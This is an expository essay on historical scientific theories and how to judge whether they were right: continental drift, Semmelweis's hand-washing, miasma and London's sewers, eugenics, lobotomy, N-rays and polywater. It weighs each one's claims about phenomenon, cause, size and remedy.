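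Oreskes denies that geologists rejected drift for lack of a mechanism. She notes that they debated mechanisms vigorously, and that by 1929 Holmes had proposed one close to the modern view. In his account, radioactive heat drives slow convection currents in the Earth's interior, which carry the continents along at about 5 centimetres a year. Her claim seems too strong, since the lack of an adequate force was among the main objections at the New York symposium and remained one of Jeffreys's two chief arguments for decades. But this was a problem for geologists everywhere, so it can't explain why Americans were so much more hostile to drift than Europeans.

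### Magnetic rocks and the sea floor

In the 1950s British geophysicists reopened the question with evidence that neither side had in Wegener's lifetime. As lava cools below about 600°C, its iron minerals lock in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The field is level at the equator and vertical at the poles, so the angle at which a rock's magnetism dips gives the latitude where it cooled. The tangent of the dip is twice the tangent of the latitude, so a dip of 49° means a latitude of 30°. Geologists can use rocks of different ages from one continent to plot where the magnetic pole appears to have been at each time. They call this curve a polar wander path.

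A single path can't show whether the pole or the continent moved. But if only the pole had moved, every continent would give the same path, and in 1956 Keith Runcorn showed that the paths for Europe and North America differ. Other measurements indicated that India had moved 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres north. This evidence should have persuaded more people than it did. Allan Cox and Richard Doell reviewed the results in 1960 and thought a rapidly changing magnetic field might be a more plausible explanation. Jeffreys doubted that minerals could reliably hold their magnetism for so long.

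Evidence from the sea floor was harder to dismiss. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea of convection currents and proposed that new sea floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges and moves outwards on both sides. Geophysicists had also discovered that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, so that a compass needle would point south. *Magnetic anomalies over oceanic ridges* (Vine and Matthews, 1963) combined the two ideas. If both were right, the sea floor should carry stripes of normal and reversed magnetism parallel to each ridge, and the stripes on one side should mirror those on the other. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea that year, but two journals rejected his paper as too speculative.

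An aerial magnetic survey south of Iceland, published in 1966, showed an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern. In *Spreading of the ocean floor; new evidence*, Vine (1966) used the known dates of magnetic reversals to calculate the expected pattern and found that it agreed remarkably well with the observed patterns. He conceded that he and Matthews had very little concrete evidence for the idea when they proposed it.

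The stripes also give a speed. The last reversal happened about 780,000 years ago, and south of Iceland the rock that has formed since then reaches roughly 8 kilometres from the middle of the ridge:

8 km ÷ 780,000 years = 800,000 cm ÷ 780,000 years ≈ 1 cm a year

The other side moves away equally fast, which widens that part of the Atlantic by about 2 centimetres a year. Wegener's estimate of 19 metres a year for Greenland was nearly a thousand times too high.

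Cores drilled in the South Atlantic provided an independent check. They showed that the sediment directly on the rocky floor gets steadily older with distance from the ridge, up to 75 million years, which implies that the seafloor spread 2 centimetres a year on each side. At a steady combined rate of 4 centimetres a year, the 6,220 kilometres of movement that Wegener listed between Buenos Aires and Cape Town would have taken about 155 million years. He had allowed 25 million, partly because the rock dates he relied on were far too young.

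Earthquakes provided a test for which the two sides predicted opposite results. Long cracks in the sea floor divide the ridges into segments and offset them sideways, often by hundreds of kilometres. If a fault had broken a continuous ridge and dragged the pieces apart, which was the obvious interpretation, the rocks on either side of the crack would slide in the direction of the offset. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson pointed out that if new floor spreads from each segment, the rocks must slide the opposite way. He called these cracks transform faults. Lynn Sykes, using a network of seismographs set up to detect nuclear tests, showed that the rocks do slide the way Wilson had said, and few people doubted transform faults after that.

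Plate tectonics, the theory that emerged in 1967 and 1968, differs from Wegener's in more than its driving force. Wegener's continents ploughed through a passive ocean floor. In the modern theory, the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates some 80 to 100 kilometres thick, and most of the big ones carry both continent and sea floor. A continent therefore does not have to push through anything, which answers Jeffreys's objection about the strength of the rock. New floor forms at the ridges, and old floor sinks back into the interior beneath the deep ocean trenches, where earthquakes mark its descent. Jeffreys never accepted the theory and was still arguing against it in 1976, aged 85.

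### Two clinics in Vienna

Childbed fever is an infection that can develop within days of giving birth, and it was often fatal in the nineteenth century. The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on different days. Doctors and medical students worked in the first, and midwives in the second. Semmelweis, who became an assistant in the first clinic in 1846, later published the number of mothers who died in each.

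| Year | First clinic (doctors) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1848, the first full year of chlorine washing | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

The day a woman arrived decided which clinic she entered, so the two groups were probably much alike, and bad air over the city would have affected both. In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife pricked him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as those of the dead mothers. Semmelweis realised that the doctors and students came to the delivery room straight from dissecting corpses, while the midwives did no dissections. Chlorinated lime removed the smell of corpses that soap left on the hands, so in May he made everyone in the first clinic wash with it.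 The death rate there fell from 18% in April to 2% in June.

This is strong evidence, though not as clean as a modern trial. Childbed fever came and went in epidemics, and the second clinic's death rate also fell by 1.5 percentage points between 1846 and 1848. But the first clinic's rate fell by 10 points, and the years-long gap between the clinics disappeared.

Semmelweis first blamed childbed fever on particles from corpses. Then a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb entered the clinic, and most of the women whom the doctors examined after her died. He widened the theory to decaying animal matter from any source, living or dead, and eventually insisted that this caused every case of the disease. The actual cause is bacteria, chiefly streptococci, which Louis Pasteur identified in patients in 1879. Chlorinated lime removes the smell of decaying matter, but it worked because it also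 kills bacteria. The difference matters in practice because a healthy midwife can carry streptococci in her throat, and Semmelweis's theory would give no reason to suspect her.

Johann Klein, who ran the first clinic, did not believe that doctors' hands could transmit the disease. Assistants normally received a two-year extension, as those before and after Semmelweis did, but Klein let him go in 1849. Other critics had better arguments. Early accounts by Semmelweis's friends mentioned only corpses as a source of infection, and doctors knew of outbreaks in places where nobody did autopsies. Semmelweis did not publish his full case until 1861, and he followed it with open letters accusing prominent obstetricians of murder. None of this explains why hospitals didn't try the washing, which was cheap, and count the deaths. He died in an asylum in 1865, before most doctors accepted that germs cause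 disease.

### Sewers built on a false theory

Semmelweis's theory was nearer the truth than the one behind the sanitary reforms of the same years. That theory, which most doctors then believed, was miasma, the idea that foul air from rotting matter causes epidemics. Edwin Chadwick, the leading English reformer, told a parliamentary committee in 1846 that any intense smell was itself disease. He wanted drains, sewers and clean water to carry filth away from people's homes.

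In the long run this worked very well, because the filth did contain the germs of cholera and typhoid. But the mistake about the cause first made things worse. Under the miasma theory, moving sewage from cellars to the river was an obvious improvement, so in the late 1840s London's authorities flushed smelly cesspools into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank. Cholera killed about 14,000 people in the city in 1848 and 1849.

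The physician John Snow thought people caught cholera by swallowing something in the water. In 1854 two companies supplied water to neighbouring houses in south London, one from a stretch of the Thames polluted with sewage and the other from a cleaner stretch upstream. In the first seven weeks of that year's epidemic, Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 among the second's. Neighbours breathed the same air, so miasma, or bad air, could hardly explain the difference.

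After the smell of the Thames became unbearable in 1858, Parliament allowed London's Metropolitan Board of Works to borrow about £3 million for Joseph Bazalgette's sewers, which carried the city's waste downstream. Londoners repaid the loan through a local tax, and many of them still thought the sewers' purpose was to clean the air. London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, struck mainly in the East End, where the new system was not yet working.

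### Scoring the parts

Each of these theories makes claims about whether something happens, what causes it, how large it is and, for the medical theories, what to do about it. The scores below treat each claim separately.

| | Phenomenon | Cause | Size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener | Right: continents move | Wrong: pole-flight force and tides | Mostly wrong: Greenland's speed nearly 1,000 times too high | None needed |
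| Semmelweis | Right: doctors' hands spread childbed fever | Partly right: contaminated hands, but bacteria rather than decay | Mostly right: most of the first clinic's excess deaths, though not every case everywhere | Right: chlorine washing |
| Sanitary reformers | Right: filth and epidemics go together | Wrong: foul air | Too large: they blamed filth for diseases such as smallpox | Right in the end: sewers and clean water |

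All three theories were right about the phenomenon, and both medical remedies worked, but none of the theories was fully right about the cause. Whether they count as three failures or three successes depends on whether a theory must be correct in every part or only in outline. The ulcer bacterium theory, by contrast, does well on either standard. These three cases can't supply a base rate, because people remember them for being right in outline, but they do show that a base rate means little unless we specify whether it measures being right about the phenomenon, the cause or the remedy.

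The split also shows how much a refuted mechanism should count against a theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a geologist in 1922 gave a 60% chance that continents move, and a 30% chance that Wegener had the right forces if they did. The full theory then had a probability of 18%, and movement from some other cause had 42%. Jeffreys's calculation rules out the full theory, which leaves 82%, and movement from another cause is 42 points of that. The geologist's confidence that continents move should therefore drop from 60% to about 51%. A geologist who also started at 60%, but was 90% sure that no other force could move continents, should drop to about 13%. Jeffreys's calculation was therefore strong evidence against drift only for people who thought another mechanism was unlikely, and after 1929 they could read about one in Holmes's work.

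Nearly every failed theory got something right, so scoring a theory in parts makes it easy to count a failure as a success. Bloodletting, for example, could get credit because the doctors who practiced it were right that their patients were ill. It is probably fairest to score the claim that was in dispute at the time. Wegener's opponents denied that continents move at all, and Semmelweis's denied that doctors were carrying the disease to their patients, so both men count as vindicated, whatever they got wrong about the cause. When the dispute is about a danger, as with AI existential risk, the size of the danger may matter most.

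By the same rule, the sanitary reformers don't count as vindicated rebels, because hardly anyone disputed that filth was unhealthy. Snow disputed the theory that foul air spread cholera, which specialists had accepted and which was false.

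## Accepted and then abandoned: eugenics and lobotomy

Unlike the theory of foul air, which Victorian doctors inherited, eugenics and lobotomy were new when scientists took them up. Each spread from a single proposer to universities, hospitals and governments. Both failed, so anyone who treated their acceptance as proof would have been wrong, but someone who checked the evidence could have found serious problems with either one almost from the start.

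### From Galton to the Supreme Court

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. The idea had little organised support until after 1900, when biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments and began to work out the rules of heredity. The Eugenics Education Society started in London in 1907 and had more than 1,000 members by the First World War, including many doctors, politicians and clergy. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, welcomed delegates to the first international eugenics congress in 1912 (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026, *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*). He later became the first president of Britain's society for geneticists.

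The American movement had more money. The historian Allen's *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (2011) reports that the Carnegie Institution funded the biologist Charles Davenport's research station at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, from 1904. In 1910 the Harriman family paid for a Eugenics Record Office there, and Carnegie later took over the cost. Charles Eliot, a former president of Harvard, was a vice-president of the 1912 congress and praised Indiana's sterilization law as a model for "all free states". Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's eugenics era* (2016) describes his activities as well within the university's intellectual mainstream. According to Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Popularization*, by 1928 American colleges taught eugenics in 376 courses with about 20,000 students, and most high school science textbooks of the period presented it as legitimate science.

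Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907, and about thirty states eventually had one. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one. The state wanted to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman in one of its institutions, on the grounds that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all "feebleminded". Officials gave this loose label to people they considered mentally slow, and often to people whose conduct they disliked. The evidence against the baby, who later made her school's honour roll, was that a social worker thought she looked "not quite normal" at seven months.

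Historians usually estimate that American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under these laws, and that Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000. European democracies passed such laws too. The historian Diane Paul notes in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* that all the Scandinavian countries adopted compulsory sterilization between 1933 and 1940. Britain never did, although its eugenicists campaigned hard for voluntary sterilization.

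### One gene for feeblemindedness

The programme depended on several factual claims. Eugenicists said that single genes caused feeblemindedness, pauperism and criminality, and that the nation was deteriorating because people with these genes were having more children than everyone else. They also said that stopping those people from having children would soon fix the problem. Davenport wrote in 1912 that if society segregated them for one generation, "the crop of defectives will be reduced to practically nothing."

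The best-known evidence for the genetic claim came from the psychologist Henry Goddard. He published family trees in which feeblemindedness seemed to follow Mendel's rules for a recessive trait, one that appears only in people who get a copy of the gene from each parent. His book about a New Jersey family he called the Kallikaks was a bestseller. Later researchers found confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication throughout his work.

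Davenport's office collected its data in much the same way. It sent fieldworkers to interview families and their neighbours. One fieldworker classified a Pennsylvania man who had been dead for almost fifty years because old settlers remembered him as a "peculiar, silly old fellow". If two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, investigators assumed that both carried the gene, then searched the family's history for relatives they could call feebleminded. Because they had so much freedom to decide who was feebleminded, they could make almost any family fit the theory. Davenport also attributed love of the sea in the families of naval officers to a recessive gene. In 1916 he published family trees as evidence that pellagra was hereditary, but pellagra comes from a lack of niacin in the diet, and relatives often shared the disease because they ate the same food.

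Support for Goddard's theory that feeblemindedness was a Mendelian recessive looked broader than it was. Edward East, a Harvard geneticist, repeated the theory in 1917, citing Goddard. Reginald Punnett, a professor of genetics at Cambridge, relied on East. The statistician Ronald Fisher then used Goddard's data in his reply to Punnett. Because all three drew on Goddard's work, directly or indirectly, their agreement added very little to the evidence.

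The claim about pauperism was no better founded. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer et al., 2021) reports that Fisher himself criticised a study of pauper families in East London because it had no control group and no data that could separate heredity from environment. The single-gene theory of feeblemindedness lost its remaining credibility in 1938, when the physician Lionel Penrose published a survey of patients at an institution in Colchester. He found many causes, some genetic and some environmental, among people who had all received the same label.

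### Was the nation deteriorating?

In the early 1920s Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office under Davenport, told a committee of Congress that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had an inherited tendency to crime. His evidence was a survey of prisons, which held more inmates of those nationalities than their share of the population would predict. In 1924 Joseph Gilman, who taught business administration at Pittsburgh, found several flaws in the analysis. Laughlin had not corrected for age or sex, although most prisoners are young men and so were a large proportion of recent immigrants. He had compared prisoners in 1921 with the census of 1910, which missed a decade of immigration. Prisons in the north-east, where immigrants were concentrated, had also answered his survey at a much higher rate than prisons elsewhere. Congress sharply restricted immigration from southern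 and eastern Europe in 1924.

The psychologist Carl Brigham made a similar argument from the army's First World War intelligence tests. He found that recent immigrants scored lower than those who had lived in the United States longer, and concluded that the quality of immigrants was falling. An obvious alternative explanation is that people do better on an American test after some years in America. The journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that scores were even more closely correlated with years of schooling. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930.

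Better evidence came from Scotland, where researchers gave the same intelligence test to nearly every eleven-year-old in 1932 and again in 1947. If less intelligent parents were having more children and passing on their low intelligence, the average score should have dropped, but it rose slightly. Children may have got better at taking tests, which could have hidden a small genetic decline, but the visible deterioration that eugenicists had warned about did not happen.

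### How slowly selection works

The promise of a quick remedy would have failed even if Goddard had been right about the gene. Suppose a condition is recessive, and let q be the proportion of all copies of the gene that are the harmful version. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a child has a q² chance of inheriting two harmful copies, and therefore the condition, and a 2q(1 − q) chance of inheriting exactly one. If 1 person in 100 has the condition, q is 0.1, and 18 people in 100 are carriers who show no sign of it.

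Now suppose that nobody with the condition has children. Every parent then has one copy or none. Carriers make up 2q/(1 + q) of the parents and pass the gene on half the time, so its frequency in the next generation is q/(1 + q). Repeating this for n generations from a starting frequency of q₀ gives:

qₙ = q₀ / (1 + nq₀), or equivalently 1/qₙ = 1/q₀ + n

Each generation therefore adds exactly 1 to 1/q. When 1 person in 100 has the condition, 1/q is 10. For only 1 person in 1,000 to have it, 1/q must reach 31.6, which takes about 22 generations. Getting to 1 in 10,000 takes another 68, and 1 in 100,000 another 216, a total of 306 generations, or roughly 9,000 years. Progress slows because, as the gene becomes rarer, a larger proportion of its copies are in healthy carriers, whom the policy doesn't affect.

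Punnett published this argument in 1917, after consulting the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Starting from East's estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feebleminded, he wrote that reducing the figure to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years (the formula gives 298 generations). Opponents of sterilization quoted him for years. But Punnett was a committed eugenicist, and he concluded that eugenicists should find the carriers and restrict their reproduction too.

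Preventing carriers of serious recessive defects from having children would have meant restricting most people. Penrose (1946) estimated in his inaugural lecture at University College London that about two people in three carry at least one such defect.

Fisher replied to Punnett in 1924 without disputing the formula. He pointed out that on Punnett's own assumptions the number of affected people would fall by 17.4% in the first generation and by more than 40% in three, which would spare a good deal of misery and public expense. The arithmetic is correct if 1 person in 100 has the condition, because (10/11)² is 0.826, but the formula gives very different results for some other starting frequencies.

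| People affected at the start | Fall after one generation | Fall after three generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17.4% | 40.8% |
| 3 in 1,000 (East's estimate) | 10.1% | 26.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 5.7% |

Fisher also argued that feebleminded people tended to marry one another, which would concentrate the gene in people the policy could reach and make the policy work faster. This reasoning is valid for recessive genes, but he relied on Goddard's data for the facts.

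*Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) traces what happened to the 17% figure. The Eugenics Society, as the London group was by then called, distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Its president asked him for another pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to impress doctors. Doctors who worked in institutions were skeptical. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold said that only about 5% of certified patients had parents who were also certified, so sterilizing patients could prevent at most 5% of cases.

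Tredgold's observation also counts against the single-gene theory. If 1 person in 100 had the condition and mating was random, a child with two copies of the gene would have two unaffected parents with probability (1 − 0.1)², or 81%. The other 19% of patients should have had at least one affected parent, nearly four times as many as Tredgold saw. Perhaps affected people had few children, or perhaps the gene did not exist. In either case, sterilization would achieve much less than Fisher's figure. By October 1930 members of the society's sterilization committee were afraid to mention that figure, and the second edition of their pamphlet left it out. Parliament rejected their bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

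### What survives

Eugenicists were right that many human traits are partly heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that comes from genetic differences. Twin studies typically put it at around 80% for height and at half or more for adults' intelligence test scores. Some forms of intellectual disability are caused by a single gene. Selection can also change the average of a trait, as breeding has changed the size of farm animals since medieval times. Collins's *Eugenics and regression to the mean* argues that this is true of human traits too, against critics who deny it.

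The programme would still have had little effect. For a trait that many genes influence, the change in the next generation's average is roughly the heritability multiplied by the difference between the parents' average and the population's. Suppose the heritability of intelligence scores is 50%, and a government prevents the lowest-scoring 1% of the population from having children. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the remaining parents would average about 100.4 and their children about 100.2. Farmers get large changes because they breed from a small minority of their animals in every generation, so a government that wanted similar results would have to stop most people from having children.

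Changing the environment can do far more. In many countries, intelligence test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change to explain, although psychologists disagree about what the gains mean. Europeans also grew about 10 centimetres taller in a century, even though height is highly heritable. Penrose argued in 1949 that a slightly better environment could easily outweigh any genetic effect of differences in family size.

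Phenylketonuria is the sort of condition eugenicists had in mind. It is recessive and, without treatment, causes severe intellectual disability. But it affects only about 1 baby in 10,000, so by the formula even perfect selection would reduce it by 2% in a generation. Untreated patients rarely had children anyway. Doctors now test newborns and put those who have it on a special diet, which prevents most of the damage. Many other severe disabilities come from new mutations that neither parent carries, so sterilizing parents could not have prevented them.

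Other parts of eugenics were value judgments, which evidence could not refute. Eugenicists believed that some people's children were worth more to the nation than others', and that the state could properly decide who should have children. Even if Davenport had been right about the genetics, sterilizing Carrie Buck against her will would still have been wrong because it violated her rights. One stated objection to the British bill that failed in 1931 was that people whom the law classed as mentally deficient could not knowingly consent to the operation, which is just as strong an objection if the condition is hereditary.

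The moral and factual claims did affect each other, because people who already thought certain others should not have children had little reason to examine the evidence closely. The claims still need separate scores. "Eugenics was wrong" applies to both kinds, but only the factual claims belong in a count of how often accepted scientific ideas turn out to be false. The claims about a single gene, national deterioration and a quick remedy were false, while the claim that mental traits are heritable held up. A single entry for eugenics in a list of past scientific errors would leave out most of these distinctions.

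### Whether scientists agreed

People who reject the scientific consensus on climate change sometimes cite eugenics as an earlier consensus that was wrong. Naomi Oreskes replies in a Portside interview (*Naomi Oreskes*) that "there never was any consensus among scientists on eugenics." She says socialist biologists in Britain, such as J. B. S. Haldane and Huxley (presumably Julian), condemned its bias against the working class.

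Eugenics drew plenty of criticism. In 1913 David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London wrote that the American studies of feeblemindedness used biased data, contradicted themselves and reached conclusions the data did not justify. The anthropologist Franz Boas complained in 1916 that eugenicists assumed traits were hereditary instead of finding out. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who was among the most distinguished geneticists alive and won a Nobel Prize in 1933, objected in *Evolution and Genetics* (1925) that nobody could identify a gene for feeblemindedness before defining where feeblemindedness began and ended. He added that families with a long history of crime and drink had also lived for generations in demoralizing conditions.

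But most of these critics were attacking bad eugenics, and several still supported eugenics itself. Heron was a eugenicist who feared that careless work would discredit the cause. Haldane helped found Oxford's eugenics society in 1913, and in 1924 he praised the national society for persuading intelligent people to have more children. In the same collection of essays, he wrote that science justified many American deeds in the name of eugenics about as well as the gospels justified the Inquisition. Julian Huxley campaigned for sterilization in the national newspapers. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* reports that most geneticists still thought affected people should not have children, even after learning how little sterilization would achieve.

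Oreskes is therefore right about the specific claims and mostly wrong about the general aim. In the 1920s geneticists widely agreed that heredity strongly influenced the mind and that society should take some interest in who had children, but not that one gene caused feeblemindedness. In 1924 the zoologist Herbert Jennings called the idea of one gene for each trait "dead", and thought that well-informed geneticists had given it up ten or fifteen years earlier. If he was right, the Supreme Court decided *Buck v. Bell* more than a decade after those geneticists had abandoned the simple genetics that made sterilization laws look reasonable. Eugenics was mainstream by the definition used here, because institutions that relied on scientists treated it as established, but the claims that mattered most to legislators were among those with the weakest expert support.

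An outsider would have had some trouble discovering this. According to Hektoen International, Paul Popenoe, who edited the *Journal of Heredity*, had no formal scientific training and promoted eugenics energetically. Britain's Genetical Society also stayed out of the public argument, even when other scientific societies spoke up. In 1934, after a Nazi official had defined a Jew by percentage of "blood", a member proposed that the society be free to comment on claims about heredity in the press. Members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five. Haldane, the president, privately sympathised with it but feared splitting the society.

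### Refuted early, abandoned late

Paul argues that better genetics did not end eugenics, though geneticists like to think it did, because the dates don't fit. Hardy's theorem appeared in 1908, and Punnett applied it to feeblemindedness in 1917, yet sterilization became more popular in the 1930s. She suggests that the Depression was responsible, since it was cheaper to sterilize people and release them than to keep them in institutions. Few eugenicists changed sides because of the theorem. They stopped promising to eliminate feeblemindedness in a generation or two but still supported the same policies, on the grounds that a small reduction was better than none. Even Jennings, who did a lot to explain the theorem to the public, wrote that "every case saved is a gain."

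News of Nazi atrocities caused widespread revulsion after 1945, but it did not end eugenics either. In the 1950s and 1960s Francis Crick, Linus Pauling and other prominent scientists argued that society could no longer leave reproduction to chance. Textbook History shows that eugenics remained in American college textbooks into the 1960s. According to Paul, eugenics finally lost its respectability by the mid-1970s, mainly because the civil rights, patients' rights and women's movements made reproduction a private matter.

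Paul probably understates the effect of scientific criticism, at least on the institutions that paid for eugenics. Carnegie twice sent a committee of scientists to inspect the Eugenics Record Office in the 1930s. The second reported that the office was indexing huge quantities of material that was unlikely ever to be valuable to anyone. Carnegie stopped the funding at the end of 1939, by which time Davenport had retired and Laughlin was ill. Penrose, who held the Galton chair of eugenics in London from 1945, turned its journal into the *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954. Paul also concedes that she looked mostly at geneticists, and that doctors or social workers might have changed their minds for other reasons.

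The delay makes it harder to count accepted ideas that failed. The single-gene theory was in serious trouble by 1925, but someone counting in 1930 by what universities taught would have recorded eugenics as a success. People dropped eugenics largely for moral and political reasons, so its abandonment is weak evidence that its factual claims were false. The evidence against those claims is Penrose's survey, Gilman's reanalysis and the arithmetic.

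### Moniz's twenty patients

Lobotomy went through the same stages much faster. In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began operating on psychiatric patients to damage the connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. At first he and a surgeon, Almeida Lima, injected alcohol through holes drilled in the skull. Later they cut the nerve fibres with a wire loop. Moniz was already a respected scientist who had found a way to show the brain's blood vessels on X-rays. He thought many mental illnesses came from nerve cells that had stuck together abnormally, so that impulses kept following the same paths.

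Moniz had very little evidence for this. He was encouraged by a talk in London about two chimpanzees whose frontal lobes had been removed. According to EBSCO's *Egas Moniz Develops the Prefrontal Lobotomy*, which draws on the historian Elliot Valenstein, one chimpanzee became calmer and the other became more temperamental and uncooperative. Moniz ignored the second animal, and the Nobel committee repeated his version of the experiment in 1949.

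Moniz reported that 70% of his first twenty patients were cured or improved. El-Hai notes in *Godfather of the Lobotomy* that Moniz had followed them for only a few weeks. Moniz also judged the results himself and had no comparison group. Serious mental illness often comes and goes, and doctors are most likely to try a drastic treatment when a patient is at their worst, so some of the twenty would probably have improved without the operation. A patient with a damaged frontal lobe may also be quieter without being any better. Acid-reducing treatment for ulcers also looked like a cure to doctors who followed their patients for only a few weeks.

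Critics immediately attacked Moniz's results and theory. Other doctors copied him anyway, including the American neurologist Walter Freeman and the surgeon James Watts, who began operating in 1936. Proto (2015) attributes the operation's rapid spread in the United States to overcrowded mental hospitals, whose psychiatrists were desperate for new treatments. Freeman later developed a version without drilling, in which he hammered an ice pick through the eye socket into the brain.

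Proto gives an estimate of 60,000 American lobotomies between 1936 and 1956, which seems high. An encyclopedia article on Akarinohon gives a total of almost 20,000 by 1951. Both figures could be right only if surgeons performed about 40,000 more in the next five years, when drugs were already beginning to replace the operation.

Moniz shared the 1949 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering "the therapeutic value of leucotomy in certain psychoses", leucotomy being his name for the operation. A Nobel Prize is not always strong evidence that an idea is correct. When Moniz received his, doctors were still disputing whether the operation's benefits outweighed the harm, whereas Marshall and Warren received theirs more than a decade after controlled trials had shown that antibiotics stop ulcers from coming back.

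Lobotomy failed by the standard of the claim in dispute. It calmed some patients, and a few surgeons still destroy very small areas of the brain to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder when nothing else has helped. But the original operation could seriously alter a patient's personality, and nobody found the stuck nerve cells that were supposed to justify it. As with eugenics, the evidence against it was available years before most people acted on it. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Egas Moniz* dates lobotomy's steep decline to the 1950s, when drugs for mental illness arrived. Many hospitals had taken up the operation because they had no other way to manage patients they could not cure. From 1954, American hospitals could give those patients chlorpromazine instead.

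## Short-lived enthusiasms: N-rays, polywater and cold fusion

Lobotomy lasted about twenty years as a respectable treatment, and eugenics lasted longer. Physicists and chemists have also believed in things that did not exist, but usually for a much shorter time. N-rays, a new kind of radiation announced in France in 1903, had few defenders left by 1907. Western chemists became interested in polywater, a supposed new form of water, in the late 1960s, and its main proponent gave it up in 1973. Most physicists rejected cold fusion, the claim that a small electrochemical cell could produce nuclear energy at room temperature, within a few months of its announcement in 1989, though a few researchers still work on it.

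### Rays that only some people could see

René Blondlot was a well-regarded physicist at the University of Nancy and a member of the French Academy of Sciences. He said that N-rays passed through aluminium and brightened any faint light they fell on. To detect them, an observer sat in a dark room, watched a small spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint, and judged by eye whether it had become brighter.

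With this method, Blondlot and others found N-rays nearly everywhere. Hot wires, tempered steel and human nerves seemed to emit them, and chloroform seemed to stop a metal from doing so. Hines counts at least 30 confirming papers in less than a year in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. The psychologist Henri Piéron found 176 original papers from 1903 to 1906, according to The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907). MIT Libraries (2011) put the number of articles at nearly 300.

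Many physicists in Germany and Britain saw nothing. In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood went to see the experiments, and he described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. In one experiment, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The observer moved a thin painted line across the spectrum to find its bright bands, and said he could locate them to within a tenth of a millimetre, although the beam was about 3 millimetres wide. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the observer still reported the bands in the same places. Wood then asked the experimenter and his assistant to use the rays to tell which way round the prism stood. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue.

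Wood also secretly replaced a steel file, which supposedly gave off N-rays, with a piece of wood of the same size. His colleague could still see a dim clock face better when Wood held up the substitute. Photographs of the spark seemed to be more objective evidence, but the spark's brightness varied by about 25% from moment to moment, and the experimenter moved the plate by hand every five seconds, knowing which image was supposed to come out brighter. Wood thought the experimenter might be unknowingly giving that image slightly longer exposures.

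The *Revue Scientifique* proposed a simple test. Someone would seal lead in some of a set of identical boxes and tempered steel in the others, and Blondlot would say which ones emitted N-rays. He refused, because "the phenomena were far too delicate for such a trial". Some of his defenders suggested that only Latin brains were sensitive enough to detect the rays, since fog had dulled the British and beer the Germans. After Wood's letter, the French Academy received only one more paper confirming the rays.

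### Dirty water

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the provincial Soviet city of Kostroma, condensed water vapour in glass tubes as thin as a hair. After a few weeks the liquid had separated into two parts, one of them denser than water. Boris Deryagin, who directed a leading institute in Moscow, took over the research. His group found that the denser liquid froze at about −40°C and boiled at around 200°C, and he came to believe it was the most stable form of water.

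Hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union noticed Deryagin's work until he spoke at a conference in Nottingham in 1966, and even there Brian Pethica of Unilever was the only British scientist to take much interest. Pethica's laboratory repeated the work and confirmed the liquid's odd properties. In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland, a respected spectroscopist, reported in *Science* that the liquid's spectrum matched no known substance. He and his colleagues proposed that the water molecules had linked up in a honeycomb pattern, and named the liquid polywater. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) quotes the physicist J. D. Bernal calling it the century's most important physical-chemical discovery. Another physicist warned in *Nature* that polywater might turn all the water on Earth into more polywater.

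That warning contains a good argument against polywater. If polywater were the most stable form of water, and contact with glass or quartz were enough to produce it, the oceans should have turned into it long ago, because they have been in contact with silica for millions of years. Deryagin had also obtained strange liquids from acetone, whose molecules cannot link up as the honeycomb required. *Polywater* (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972), a Canadian government report, points out that reactions at the glass surface could have made new compounds, and that Deryagin had not analysed his samples for them.

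The obvious alternative explanation was that something had dissolved in the water. Deryagin replied that he got the same results with quartz tubes, and that quartz barely dissolves. Supporters added that the liquid kept its properties after distillation, which normally removes impurities. But the surface of a freshly drawn quartz tube is disordered and dissolves more easily than ordinary quartz, and some silicon and boron compounds can survive distillation. To settle the matter, chemists had to analyse the liquid, but according to Time's *Doubts about Polywater*, the world's entire supply would hardly have filled a vodka glass.

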